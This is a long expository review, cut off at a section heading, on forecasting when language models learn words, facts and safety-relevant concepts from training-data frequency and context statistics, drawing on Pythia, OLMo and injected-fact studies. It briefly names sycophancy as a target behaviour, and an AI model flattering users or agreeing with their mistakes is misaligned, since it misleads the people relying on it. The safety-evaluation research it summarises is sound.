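# Predicting when language models learn safety-relevant concepts from training data statistics

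## What counts as a concept being learned, and what can be counted in the training data?

Language models learn words, facts and skills at different points in training, with common words coming early and obscure facts late or never. Researchers have tried to predict this timing from statistics of the training text, mainly how often an item occurs. Such predictions matter to AI safety because some of what models learn is dangerous. If developers could tell from the data when a model will learn how to make a nerve agent, they could test for that knowledge at the right point in training, or remove the text before training starts. These predictions relate the point at which a model learned something to the number of times it appeared in the data, but there is no single agreed definition of either measurement.

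### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that reads text and gives each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or part of a word. Training means running the model on real text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Each adjustment is called a step and uses a large batch of text. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens per step.

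Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. By giving successive checkpoints the same test, a researcher can reconstruct what the model could do at each stage. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, prompted checkpoints of a small model with the words "This is". Before training, the output was a random string of words. After 100 steps it was a row of commas, and after 1,000 steps it repeated stock phrases such as "of the first". By step 10,000 the model produced "This is a great way to make a difference in your life."

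Training also divides into stages with different data. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. Mid-training comes next. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, but it usually means a shorter phase on more specialised text, such as code, mathematics and written instructions, mixed with general text. Post-training comes last and turns the model into an assistant, using example answers, preferences between answers, or rewards. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-trained on 100 billion, with a further 50 to 100 billion to train the model to handle long documents. They deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the mid-training data. A "base model",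 meaning a model before post-training, may therefore already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text, which makes it harder to show that a habit found in it came from ordinary web pages.

### Putting a date on learning

Studies of words mostly measure surprisal, $-\log_2 P(w)$, where $P(w)$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Lower surprisal means a better prediction. A probability of one half gives a surprisal of 1 bit, and a probability of one in 1,024 gives 10 bits.

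Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, used surprisal to define when a model acquires a word. They borrowed the term "age of acquisition" from research on children, where psychologists define it as the age at which 50% of children say a word. They chose 611 words from a standard checklist of early vocabulary, gathered up to 512 occurrences of each from text outside the training set, and measured each word's average surprisal at about 200 points in training. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each word's results. A word's age of acquisition is the training step where its curve crosses the midpoint between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest surprisal the model reaches for that word.

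For example, in a hypothetical model with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, guessing uniformly at random gives every token a surprisal of 15 bits. By the end of training, the surprisal of "teeth" has fallen to 5 bits because phrases like "brush your" make it easier to predict. The surprisal of "actually" never falls below 11 bits because the word can appear almost anywhere in a sentence.

| Invented figures | "teeth" | "actually" |
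|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of a random guess | 15 bits | 15 bits |
| Lowest surprisal reached | 5 bits | 11 bits |
| Halfway cutoff | 10 bits | 13 bits |
| Step at which the curve crosses the halfway cutoff | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Step at which the curve crosses a fixed cutoff of 10 bits | 10,000 | never |

The model acquires "actually" well before "teeth" by the halfway rule, but a fixed cutoff of 10 bits, applied to the same curves, has it acquiring "teeth" at step 10,000 and never acquiring "actually". The halfway cutoff is also lenient, because at 10 bits the model gives "teeth" a probability of about one in a thousand, which is 32 times better than guessing but still a poor prediction.

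The halfway cutoff is a relative threshold, since it depends on how well the model eventually does, and the fixed cutoff is an absolute one. The same choice comes up with skills, which are measured by accuracy on a task. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) dates a skill absolutely by the first checkpoint that exceeds a fixed accuracy, and relatively by the first that reaches a given share of the model's own best score. If that share is 80%, a weak model whose translation accuracy peaks at 10% passes at 8%, perhaps quite early, when it can barely translate, while a strong model that peaks at 95% has to reach 76%. This is probably why Liu and colleagues found that different models acquire skills in much the same order by absolute thresholds, but much less so by relative ones. Developers also can't use relative thresholds during a training run, because the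 model's best score isn't known until training is over.

Learning can also reverse. Chang and colleagues followed a million tokens, each in its own sentence, and found that for some, surprisal fell, rose for a long stretch and then fell again. They date acquisition to the first time surprisal crosses a threshold, so a model can "acquire" an item and later lose it. The dates are fairly reproducible, as they must be for forecasting to be much use. Across five training runs with different random starting points and data orders, ages of acquisition for the same tokens correlated at 0.84 on average.

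The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely we can date when a model learned a concept. Liu and colleagues sampled a checkpoint roughly every 20 billion tokens. Biderman and colleagues' models have regular checkpoints about 2 billion tokens apart, plus ten extra ones in the first 512 steps, when much of the early word learning happens.

### Predicting, encoding and acting

Surprisal and accuracy both measure the model's output. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. They usually do this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input and tries to tell two kinds of text apart while the model stays frozen. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, used 240 pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". On a one-billion-parameter OLMo model,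 the probe was right about 95% of the time by step 4,000.

A probe can score well here by detecting the word "betrayed", so its success doesn't show that the model had a concept of wrongdoing by then. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote other pairs in which the action stays the same and a mild word determines whether it is wrong. For example, someone lies to her parents to "protect" her brother or to "humiliate" him. With only the sentences changed, the probe first succeeded at about step 5,000 instead of about step 1,000. Even the later figure partly reflects how easily the vocabulary separates, so neither step can be taken as the point when the model learned morality.

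A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. To test that, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the model's output changes. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies facts that a model stores in a simple, linear form. In one test, the researchers edit the model's internal representation of Miles Davis and check whether the predicted instrument changes from trumpet to guitar. If it does, the representation contributes to the prediction.

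A concept can also count as learned when it shows in what the model does, such as answering a question, carrying out a procedure or agreeing with a user. For facts, this test is close to testing prediction. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) counts a fact as learned when the model correctly completes at least one sentence that links the fact's subject to its answer. For habits, the gap between behavior and prediction is much wider. A model that still flatters users may encode the difference between flattery and honest criticism perfectly well, and a probe would detect the concept even though the behavior hasn't changed.

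### Three kinds of safety-relevant concept

People worry about three kinds of things in language models, which are worth separating because the evidence about when models learn each one differs so much. Hazardous knowledge is information that helps someone do serious damage, such as which precursor chemicals yield a nerve agent. Concepts of harm and morality are the model's grasp of what is bad or forbidden, for example that betrayal is wrong. Behavioural tendencies are dispositions to act in a certain way, such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are mistaken.

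Hazardous knowledge is the easiest to count because it mostly consists of relations between named things. A passage that mentions both a chemical agent and its precursor probably states how they are related, or something close to it. Merullo and colleagues use this shortcut for ordinary facts, citing earlier work that found it quite accurate. They exclude non-factual associations, such as models associating pilots with men, because those are much harder to count. Training text need not state such an association, and "man" is not the correct answer for "pilot" in the way that "Paris" is for the capital of France.

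Moral concepts are in between. One can count words like "betray" and "steal", but the example of the brother above shows that the wrong often lies in a combination of harmless words. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate internal directions for five moral themes, including loyalty and authority, in all seven base models it examined. It is less clear what one should count in the training text to explain these directions.

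Word counts mostly fail to measure sycophancy. A forum thread in which everyone gives in to someone who is confidently wrong will rarely contain the word "sycophancy", and a document that does contain it is probably criticising it. A person or classifier has to read each document and decide whether it displays the behaviour, so the count is only as accurate as those judgements. A few tendencies do have a countable proxy, though deception and flattery have none as convenient as pronouns are for gender bias. Biderman and colleagues changed most masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the last 7% or 21% of training, which lowered a measure of gender bias on a targeted benchmark.

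### Counting in the training text

The simplest statistic is a term count, the number of times a word or phrase occurs. Scanning trillions of tokens for every query is too slow, so researchers build an index first. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, which treats every position in the corpus as the start of an entry that runs to the end of the text, and sorts these entries in dictionary order. All the entries that begin with "nerve agent" are then next to each other, so the program can calculate how many there are from the positions of the first and last. A count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, and the paper's indexes of four open corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4) cover 5 trillion tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compresses the index to 44% of the size of the text and covers 46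 terabytes, but its queries are slower. *The COUNT* (2026) provides ready-made counts of word sequences for all of Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3.

Exact matching can miss mentions of a concept and count unrelated ones. Infini-gram matches tokens, and a capital letter or a leading space changes the tokens, so *Counting Clues* (2025) had to add up four variants of each medical diagnosis it counted. Names are harder to count. A page about the Buffalo Bills football team may call it "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team", while "Buffalo" may also mean the city or the animal. Gottesman and colleagues labelled every mention in English Wikipedia, including pronouns, with the thing it refers to. For 66% to 80% of the names they tested, searching by these labels found more correct passages than searching by strings, as judged by a language model. Adding known aliases to the string search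 made it worse because the aliases matched so many irrelevant passages. Labelling 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight high-end processors, and the Olmo 3 pretraining text is more than 1,500 times as long.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise that needs less compute. It searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds and finds matches even when words are substituted, added or missing. It gives "bronze medals" a similarity of about 0.62 to "gold medal", where the maximum is 1. Anyone who counts this way has to decide which matches are paraphrases and which state a different fact.

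For facts, the more useful statistic is the co-occurrence count, the number of training sequences in which two terms appear together. Whole-corpus tools can count the documents two terms share, but not how many co-occurrences the model had processed by step 50,000. Merullo and colleagues therefore reconstructed the batches in training order and searched about 2 trillion tokens for about 10,000 terms, which took about a day on 900 processors. The main benefit of this method is the timing information, since its totals at the end of training were close to the whole-corpus counts. They were slightly lower because training splits long documents into separate sequences, so two terms from the same document can end up in different sequences.

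Corpus totals can also differ from exposures, the occurrences that reach the model during training. The Pile contains 334 billion tokens under Biderman and colleagues' tokenizer, but they trained each model on about 300 billion, so the standard models' training left out part of the corpus. They trained a second set of models on a version with near-duplicates removed, which has 207 billion tokens, and went through it about one and a half times. Each occurrence in that version therefore produced one exposure or two, depending on whether the second, partial pass included it. They advise researchers to take counts from the reconstructed batches.

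### Which models allow this kind of study

Relating dates to counts requires both the checkpoints and the data. Three families supply them and carry much of the research.

| Family | Developer | Sizes (parameters) | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | EleutherAI | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion tokens |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Allen Institute for AI | 7 and 32 billion | up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
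| Apertus 1.0 (2025) | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens |

Pythia is the smallest and oldest, and still the cleanest for experiments, because all sixteen models have 154 checkpoints and processed their training text in a known, matching order. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, continued training the Apertus models on 2 to 4 trillion more tokens, now including images and sound, and again released intermediate checkpoints. Newer releases, such as the model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), include a checkpoint from each major training stage. These checkpoints are enough to compare stages but too sparse to show when the model learned a particular word.

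Most developers who release a model's weights don't release its training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 releases. None of the 27 they class as open-weight gave enough information to reproduce the training data, while all 14 they class as open-source did. That split is partly a matter of definition, because they sorted the releases by this kind of openness. Merullo and colleagues offer a partial workaround for models with open weights and undisclosed data. They can estimate roughly how often a term occurred in the training data from how the model represents the term internally.

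Developers of the leading commercial models publish neither training data nor checkpoints, and Xu and colleagues note that the most capable models are accessible only through their owners' interfaces. Outsiders therefore cannot tell when these models learned a concept or count how often it appeared in the training data. Researchers' evidence about when models learn concepts comes from open models that are weaker than the ones people most want to forecast.

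## Do word frequency and variety of context predict when a model learns a word?

Words are the easiest things to use when testing whether training text predicts learning, because they are simple to count, many common ones are a single token, and each word's surprisal can be plotted over training as a learning curve. Psychologists have long tried to explain why children say some words before others, and the first studies of word learning in language models took their word lists, definitions and most of their predictors from that research.

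### Why children learn some words before others

Most of the evidence on children comes from the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory, a checklist of several hundred words. Parents mark the words their child understands or says, and researchers use the answers to estimate each word's age of acquisition, the age at which half of children say it.

Braginsky, Yurovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency and Variability in Children's Word Learning Across Languages*, analysed checklists for more than 32,000 children, covering about 400 words in each of ten languages. They estimated how often children hear each word from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children, and used adults' ratings of the words' meanings. Frequency was the strongest predictor on average, slightly stronger than concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something one can see or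 touch. If one word is a standard deviation more frequent than another, a child has about 26% higher odds of knowing it. Children also tended to learn words earlier when they heard them in short sentences or on their own, like "no" and "thank you". They were slower to say long words but hardly slower to understand them, perhaps because long words are hard to pronounce.

These effects depend on the type of word. Concreteness mattered more than frequency for nouns, while the number of sounds in the word mattered most for function words, the small grammatical words such as "if" and "which". The effect of frequency can even reverse. *A Computational Model Associating Learning Process, Word Attributes, and Age of Acquisition* recounts an analysis by Goodman, Dale and Li, which found that children learn more frequent words earlier within nouns and within verbs. The comparison between classes gives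 the opposite result, because children hear function words constantly but learn them late. The two patterns largely cancel out when researchers pool all the words. *It's All in the Interaction* gives a related reason why the simple correlation is often weak or absent: the words that are easiest to picture, which children learn early, tend to be less frequent.

### Frequency dominates in models

Chang and Bergen ran the same kind of analysis on four language models, which they trained on the same mixture of books and Wikipedia articles. Two were Transformers, the design behind most current language models, and two were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. In each pair, one model predicted a word from the words before it, and the other used the words on both sides. The largest model had 109 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

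Chang and Bergen used the halfway rule to calculate an age of acquisition for each of the 611 checklist words, then tried to predict it from five properties: frequency, the average length of sentences containing the word, number of letters, concreteness and word class. They used the logarithm of frequency because raw counts are very uneven. In the web corpus C4, for example, the most frequent word occurs 2.3 billion more times than the third most frequent, according to *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025). Chang and Bergen then repeated the analysis for children, using word frequencies from the speech addressed to them.

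| | LSTM | GPT-2 (Transformer) | Two-way LSTM | BERT (two-way Transformer) | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent words | earlier | earlier | earlier | earlier | earlier |
| Words in longer sentences | no clear effect | later | later | later | later |
| Words with more letters | earlier | earlier | earlier | earlier | later |
| More concrete words | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect | earlier |
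| Word class | matters | matters | no clear effect | no clear effect | matters |
| Variance explained by all five | 93% | 92% | 95% | 94% | 43% |

"Variance explained" is the share of the variation in ages of acquisition that the predictors account for. Frequency alone explained 91% to 94% in the models and about 1% in children, so nearly all of the predictive power for children comes from the other four properties, which add almost nothing for models.

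The models and children learn words in different orders. The first words the models acquired included "a", "the", "she" and "was", all among the most frequent 3%. The last included "giraffe", "popsicle" and "kitty", all from the least frequent 15%. Children start with words like "ball", "daddy" and "woof", and learn "if" late, even though it is more frequent in the speech they hear than about 90% of the words. The models also learn "yum" among their last words, although it is one of children's first.

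A word's concreteness has no detectable effect on when models learn it, presumably because models have no sensory experience. Children do learn concrete words earlier, and Chang and Bergen conclude that this isn't because of how those words are used in sentences, since models learn only from sentences and show no such advantage. Models also take longer to learn short words, which is odd because they have no information about how many letters a word has. Chang and Bergen suspect the reason is that short words tend to have more meanings.

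Data quality explains part of the gap between 94% and 43%. The models' word counts come from the exact text they trained on, while the children's come from transcripts of other families, 7.5 million tokens in all, and their ages of acquisition come from parents' reports. Braginsky and colleagues list this mismatch among the main limits of their method. Better data would probably raise the figure for children, but it's hard to see how measurement error could produce a strong effect of concreteness in children and none in models.

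Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, found another difference, which may help explain why counts work so well for models. Frank fitted a model of vocabulary growth to repeated checklists from 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In this model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

$$t^{\kappa},$$

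where $t$ is the child's age and $\kappa$ measures how quickly learning speeds up. If every hearing of a word counted equally, $\kappa$ would be 1. The estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With $\kappa = 12$, the odds rise about 32-fold between 18 and 24 months, although the child has lived only a third longer. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

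Frank then trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of conversation with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The equivalent of $\kappa$ for individual words clustered around 1. Across 180 models trained on different amounts of this text, each doubling of the data cut the remaining reducible surprisal by about a fifth. An exposure therefore contributes about as much to a model's learning late on as early on, whereas its effect on a child depends heavily on the child's age. Exposure counts should predict learning much better when each exposure has a steady effect.

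### How much of the frequency effect comes from surprisal itself?

A model can lower its surprisal for a common word without learning anything about how to use it. Chang and Bergen showed that all four models they studied passed through a stage early in training when their predictions moved towards the raw frequencies of tokens, regardless of the surrounding sentence. A model at this stage has mostly learned how common each word is.

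Learning how often a word occurs can be enough to pass the halfway cutoff. For the word "for" in one of the LSTMs, a random guess had a surprisal of 14.9 bits and the model's best average was 4.4 bits. The cutoff is therefore 9.65 bits, or a probability of about one in 800. "For" makes up roughly one in every hundred words of ordinary English, so a model that had learned only this frequency would already have "acquired" the word. "Lollipop" is so rare that its surprisal first rises above that of a random guess as the model learns token frequencies. The model can reach the cutoff for "lollipop" only by learning which contexts make it likely.

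Part of the frequency effect, then, is models learning which words are frequent. The forecast is still accurate for what it measures, but it is weaker evidence about when a model learns what a word means or how to use it. Chang and Bergen also tried cutoffs at every 10% step between a random guess and the best score, and almost every effect kept the same direction, so the exact cutoff doesn't explain the frequency effect.

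Chang and Bergen also tested whether researchers who have only a finished model can use its surprisal for a word to estimate when it learned that word. Models tended to learn a word earlier if its final surprisal was low, with a correlation of 0.88 to 0.92. But frequency affects both, and the correlation dropped to between 0.22 and 0.46 once they accounted for it. A finished model's surprisal for a word therefore adds only modestly to what the word's frequency already indicates about when the model learned it.

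### From single words to longer sequences

The same word can be easy to predict in one sentence and hard to predict in another, and averaging over hundreds of sentences hides this difference. Chang and colleagues therefore estimated when a model learned individual tokens in particular contexts. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model five times, saving 222 checkpoints per run. Each run made about six and a half passes through 5.1 billion tokens of web text. The researchers then tried to predict the age of acquisition of a million tokens in held-out text, using six properties added one at a time.

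They also used the same properties to predict the model's final surprisal for a token and how much of what it had learned about that token it lost during training. The table shows how much variance frequency explains and how many percentage points each further property adds.

| Property | Age of acquisition | Final surprisal | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the token | 76.3 | 26.8 | 8.3 |
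| Probability of the token given the previous four | +0.1 | +32.5 | +14.9 |
| Length of the preceding context | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| How common the words in the context are | +0.1 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| Variety of contexts the token appears in | +0.0 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Part of speech | +1.4 | +0.9 | +2.8 |
| All six | 78.1 | 61.2 | 27.2 |

Frequency alone predicts when a model learns a token nearly as well as all six properties together. It explains 76% of the variation, but its errors are still about half as large as those from guessing the average time for every token. Frequency is a much worse guide to how well the model eventually predicts the token, or whether the improvement lasts. The words just before the token matter more for both. For example, a model is more likely to predict "York" well, and to keep doing so, after "New" than after "visited".

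Chang and colleagues therefore expect models to learn the specialised vocabulary of fields like medicine and law late, because it is infrequent. They also expect models' predictions of these words to be unstable from one checkpoint or training run to the next. The same presumably applies to the technical vocabulary of chemical or biological weapons. If so, how well a model does on such terms at one checkpoint is weak evidence of how well it does at neighbouring checkpoints.

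The importance of local sequences reflects the order in which models learn statistics, from single tokens to longer sequences. Chang and colleagues compared their models' predictions at each checkpoint with those of simple programs that only count n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ tokens. At about step 1,000, or 33 million tokens, the models' predictions most closely matched the frequencies of single tokens (unigrams). They then came closest to the program for two-token sequences (bigrams), followed by those for three, four and five tokens, in that order. After that, the models improved mainly on less predictable continuations, which depend on longer context.

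Chang and Bergen had already found the first two stages, unigrams and then bigrams, in both LSTMs and Transformers. Reliance on the previous token is expected in an LSTM, which reads tokens in order, but a Transformer has no built-in preference for neighbouring tokens. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) extends the finding to other model sizes, other training data, and the Mamba and RWKV architectures. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity of meaning accounted for most of the models' behaviour throughout training, and their influence rose and fell in a consistent pattern. The paper suggests that next-token prediction may itself produce these stages. Its Mamba and RWKV models were small, with at most 169 million parameters and about 2 billion tokens of training.

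This is good evidence that the stages are general. The paper compares models' predictions with simple statistics and doesn't measure when models acquire each token, so it doesn't directly replicate the 76% figure.

The n-gram results also exposed a flaw in the ages of acquisition. Chang and colleagues found that tokens in more probable five-token sequences had slightly *later* ages of acquisition, although one would expect a model to learn common sequences first. The halfway rule is the likely cause. With their vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a random guess has a surprisal of 15.6 bits. If a token appears in such an unusual context that its surprisal only ever falls to 15 bits, its halfway cutoff is 15.3 bits. The model may reach that cutoff within the first few hundred steps, while it is still learning which tokens are common. The token then gets an early age of acquisition even though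 the model never learns to predict it.

The rarest 1% of sequences and the earliest 1% by age of acquisition had 122 tokens in common. For 96% of these tokens, the model never improved on a random guess by more than 5%. Surprisal for most of them was lowest within the first 1,000 steps and then rose. Dangerous knowledge is likely to involve rare sequences, so an analysis that uses only a relative threshold could record the model as having learned such a sequence very early when it never did. Also requiring some minimum absolute performance would remove these cases.

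### Does it help to see a word in varied contexts?

Two equally frequent words can differ greatly in how many different words they appear near, which researchers call contextual diversity. *When is a word in good company for learning?* (Unger, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "kitty" and "our", which each occur about 3,430 times in the paper's transcripts of speech to children. "Kitty" appears near roughly 2,600 different words, and "our" near roughly 4,200.

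The raw number of neighbours is a poor measure of a word's variety of context, because frequent words collect more neighbours. In Unger and colleagues' data, frequency explained about 99% of the variation in neighbour counts. Researchers usually correct for this by predicting a word's neighbour count from its frequency and subtracting the prediction from the actual count. On this corrected measure, "kitty" scores well below "our".

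Chang and colleagues counted how many different tokens appeared in the 30 tokens before each target, considering only the 10,000 most common tokens, and then removed the effect of frequency with a fitted curve. As the table above shows, the adjusted count did not measurably improve predictions of when a model acquires a token. Models acquired tokens with more diverse contexts very slightly later and were slightly more likely to forget them. These effects were statistically significant, but with a million examples almost any effect would be. The correlations between the properties were all below 0.2, so entering the other properties into the analysis first does not explain why context diversity added so little.

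Research on adult readers had given reason to expect more from contextual diversity. In 2006, Adelman and colleagues reported that the number of documents containing a word predicts adults' recognition speed better than the word's frequency does. *The effects of contextual diversity on lexical processing* (Norman, Taylor and Rodd, 2025) reviewed 145 experiments on diversity, which together used 31 measures of it. In the 85 that tested recognition of a word's form, such as telling real words from invented ones, people consistently did better with high-diversity words. The 13 that tested understanding of meaning gave mixed results.

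It isn't clear how much of the adult effect is due to variety of context. Norman and colleagues describe a test in which Hollis randomised the content words across documents, so that no document had a coherent topic, and then counted how many documents contained each word. The scrambled counts predicted recognition times about as well as the real ones, so a document count may be little more than another measure of frequency. Other results suggest that variety does matter. In a study of Reddit comments, Johns found that the number of different users or discussion groups using a word predicted recognition better than the number of comments containing it.

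Most of that research concerns words people already know. Learning new words may work differently, and experiments with adults have produced conflicting results. Johns, Dye and Jones found that adults recognised new words faster and more accurately after reading them in more varied texts. In *Diversity of narrative context disrupts the early stage of learning* (2023), adults remembered more about a new word's meaning when every encounter came from one story, while variety made no difference to how well they learned its form. These findings could both hold if learners need a single stable context first and benefit from variety afterwards. Li, Wong and colleagues tested this idea on 288 adults in *Anchoring does not boost the benefit of contextual diversity* and found no extra benefit from starting with one context.

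More recent evidence suggests that young children learn words later when those words appear in more varied contexts. In *The associative structure of language* (2010), Hills, Maouene and colleagues had reported that children learn words with more diverse neighbours earlier, and argued that familiar words nearby help a child work out what a new one means. Chang and Bergen (2022), in *Does Contextual Diversity Hinder Early Word Acquisition?*, repeated the analysis in five languages with a better correction for frequency and found the reverse. In English, diversity alone explained 17% of the variance in ages of acquisition, more than any other property they tested, although in French it explained only 1%. Unger and colleagues then tested two very different measures of diversity in four languages. The measures gave conflicting results before the correction for frequency, but afterwards both linked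 more consistent contexts to earlier learning in every language.

Chang and Bergen suggest that young children know too few words to use the clues in varied contexts, so variety mostly gives them more possible meanings to choose between. Older learners know enough words to use those clues. The effect has the same direction in models as in young children, but it is so much smaller in models that the similarity may not mean much.

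### What the result for models leaves open

Once frequency is known, the number of different neighbours a token has doesn't help predict when a small model acquires it. This doesn't show that variety in training data is unimportant. The dating rule is again part of the reason diversity doesn't help. If many tokens pass the halfway cutoff while the model is still learning raw frequencies, their contexts have had little chance to matter. But the rule can't fully explain the result, because diversity added only 0.3 percentage points to the prediction of final surprisal, which also depends on what the model learns later.

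Counting a word's neighbours is also a crude way to measure variety of context. A word that appears with "apple", "cracker" and "plate" has as many neighbours as one that appears with "apple", "dog" and "airplane", though the first may only come up at mealtimes. The count also doesn't show whether the training text states the same fact in several different ways, so the effect of varied wording needs separate experiments.

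These results are also correlations, and words with diverse contexts differ from other words in many ways. A cleaner test would keep the amount of text constant and change only its variety. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, did something close to this with whole datasets. They trained 17-million-parameter models on 100,000 words transcribed from recordings in 1, 3, 10 or 18 children's households. Models trained on more households were better at predicting new text drawn from all the households. Going from one household to 18 lowered surprisal by about 0.36 bits per word, according to the fitted trend. Scores on a grammar test showed no clear trend.

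Feng and Frank attributed much of the improvement to how closely word frequencies in the training text matched those in the test text. This match explained more of the variation than the number of households did. More households improved the match, which is largely why variety helped.

Both age-of-acquisition studies are also limited by their use of small models, with at most 124 million parameters, about a hundredth of the size of the largest Pythia model. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models of different sizes behaved similarly once they reached similar overall accuracy, so the early stages of training are probably similar in larger models. The same work found that larger models eventually learn some examples that smaller ones never do, usually late in training. Frequency might be a weaker predictor of when models learn these examples, and context might matter more, but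 neither study could test this.

Finally, a token isn't always a word. Chang and Bergen dropped 40 of the 651 checklist words because their tokenizer split them into pieces, and technical terms are much more likely to be split than toddlers' vocabulary. Once a model has read the first few pieces of a long chemical name, the rest are often easy to predict. Chang and colleagues did find that later pieces of words had low final surprisal, but also that models were more prone to forget them. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) tests word learning more directly by checking whether models can distinguish real words from invented ones, and concludes that models built on word pieces are worse at learning words than their surprisal suggests. Measuring when a model learns a technical term therefore requires testing the whole term, preferably with a task in which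 the model must recognise or use it.

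## How many times must a model see a fact to learn it?

A model may learn the words "Australia" and "Canberra" without learning that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The two words may appear in training text much more often than the fact that relates them. Researchers can rarely tell how many times a model has been trained on a real fact, so several groups have invented facts and added them to the training data a known number of times.

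### What a single exposure does

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) added invented facts to the training data of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3. (Hoyeon Chang is not the Chang who studied word learning.) They had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopaedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars under a prime minister named Zorgon. They then resumed training from checkpoints taken after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, using the original data in its original order, except that some sequences now began with an invented passage.

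The model saw 40 of the passages once, another 40 ten times in identical form, and the last 40 ten times in different paraphrases, with 100 steps between exposures. Training then continued on ordinary text for 1,500 steps, or about 6 billion tokens.

After every step, the researchers measured the log probability the model assigned to a phrase completing a sentence about one of the passages. Log probability is essentially surprisal with the sign reversed, so higher is better. Some test sentences came word for word from the passage, some reworded it, and some required the model to combine information from several sentences.

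Each exposure raised the log probability within a few dozen steps, and then it began to fall. The rise was largest for the word-for-word sentences and smallest for those that combined information. The first exposure to a passage had the largest effect, and later exposures had smaller, roughly equal effects.

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model, but for both, an exposure after 1.5 trillion tokens of training helped no more than one after 170 billion. This was still true when the researchers trained all three checkpoints of the larger model with the same learning rate, the setting that controls how much each step changes the parameters. Chang and colleagues conclude that models know more facts late in training because they have seen more facts more often, not because they have become better at learning them. Frank's small models were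 similarly steady in learning words.

This is encouraging for forecasting because it means exposures from different points in training are roughly comparable. The earliest part of training may be an exception, since the 1-billion-parameter model behaved erratically at 170 billion tokens, the earliest checkpoint tested.

### How quickly the gain fades

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the gain remained some time after the last exposure. They call this share retainability:

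$$R(t)=\frac{\ell(t)-\ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}}-\ell_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{before}}$ is the log probability before the first exposure, $\ell_{\text{peak}}$ is its highest value just after the last exposure, and $\ell(t)$ is its value $t$ steps after that peak. If the log probability rises from −10 to −6 and then falls to −7, the model has kept three quarters of the gain, so $R=0.75$. When $R$ reaches 0, the model predicts the phrase no better than if it had never seen the passage.

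Retainability fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps:

$$R(t_2)-R(t_1)\approx -a\,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The decay constant $a$ is the share of the original gain that the model loses each time $t$ grows tenfold. If $a$ is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the original gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. Forgetting is fast at first and then slows down. This is logarithmic decay, because the remaining gain falls in a straight line against the logarithm of time, although the paper calls it a power law.

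The table gives the decay constants for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Test sentence | Ten exposures | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word | identical | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Word for word | paraphrased | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Reworded | identical | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Reworded | paraphrased | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Combines information | identical | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
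| Combines information | paraphrased | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Several of the constants are lower at the last checkpoint, but OLMo's learning rate also falls during training, and smaller updates overwrite less. When the researchers gave all three checkpoints the same learning rate, the last one forgot the word-for-word and reworded sentences no more slowly than the others, so the lower constants don't mean that the model had become better at remembering.

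### From forgetting to a threshold

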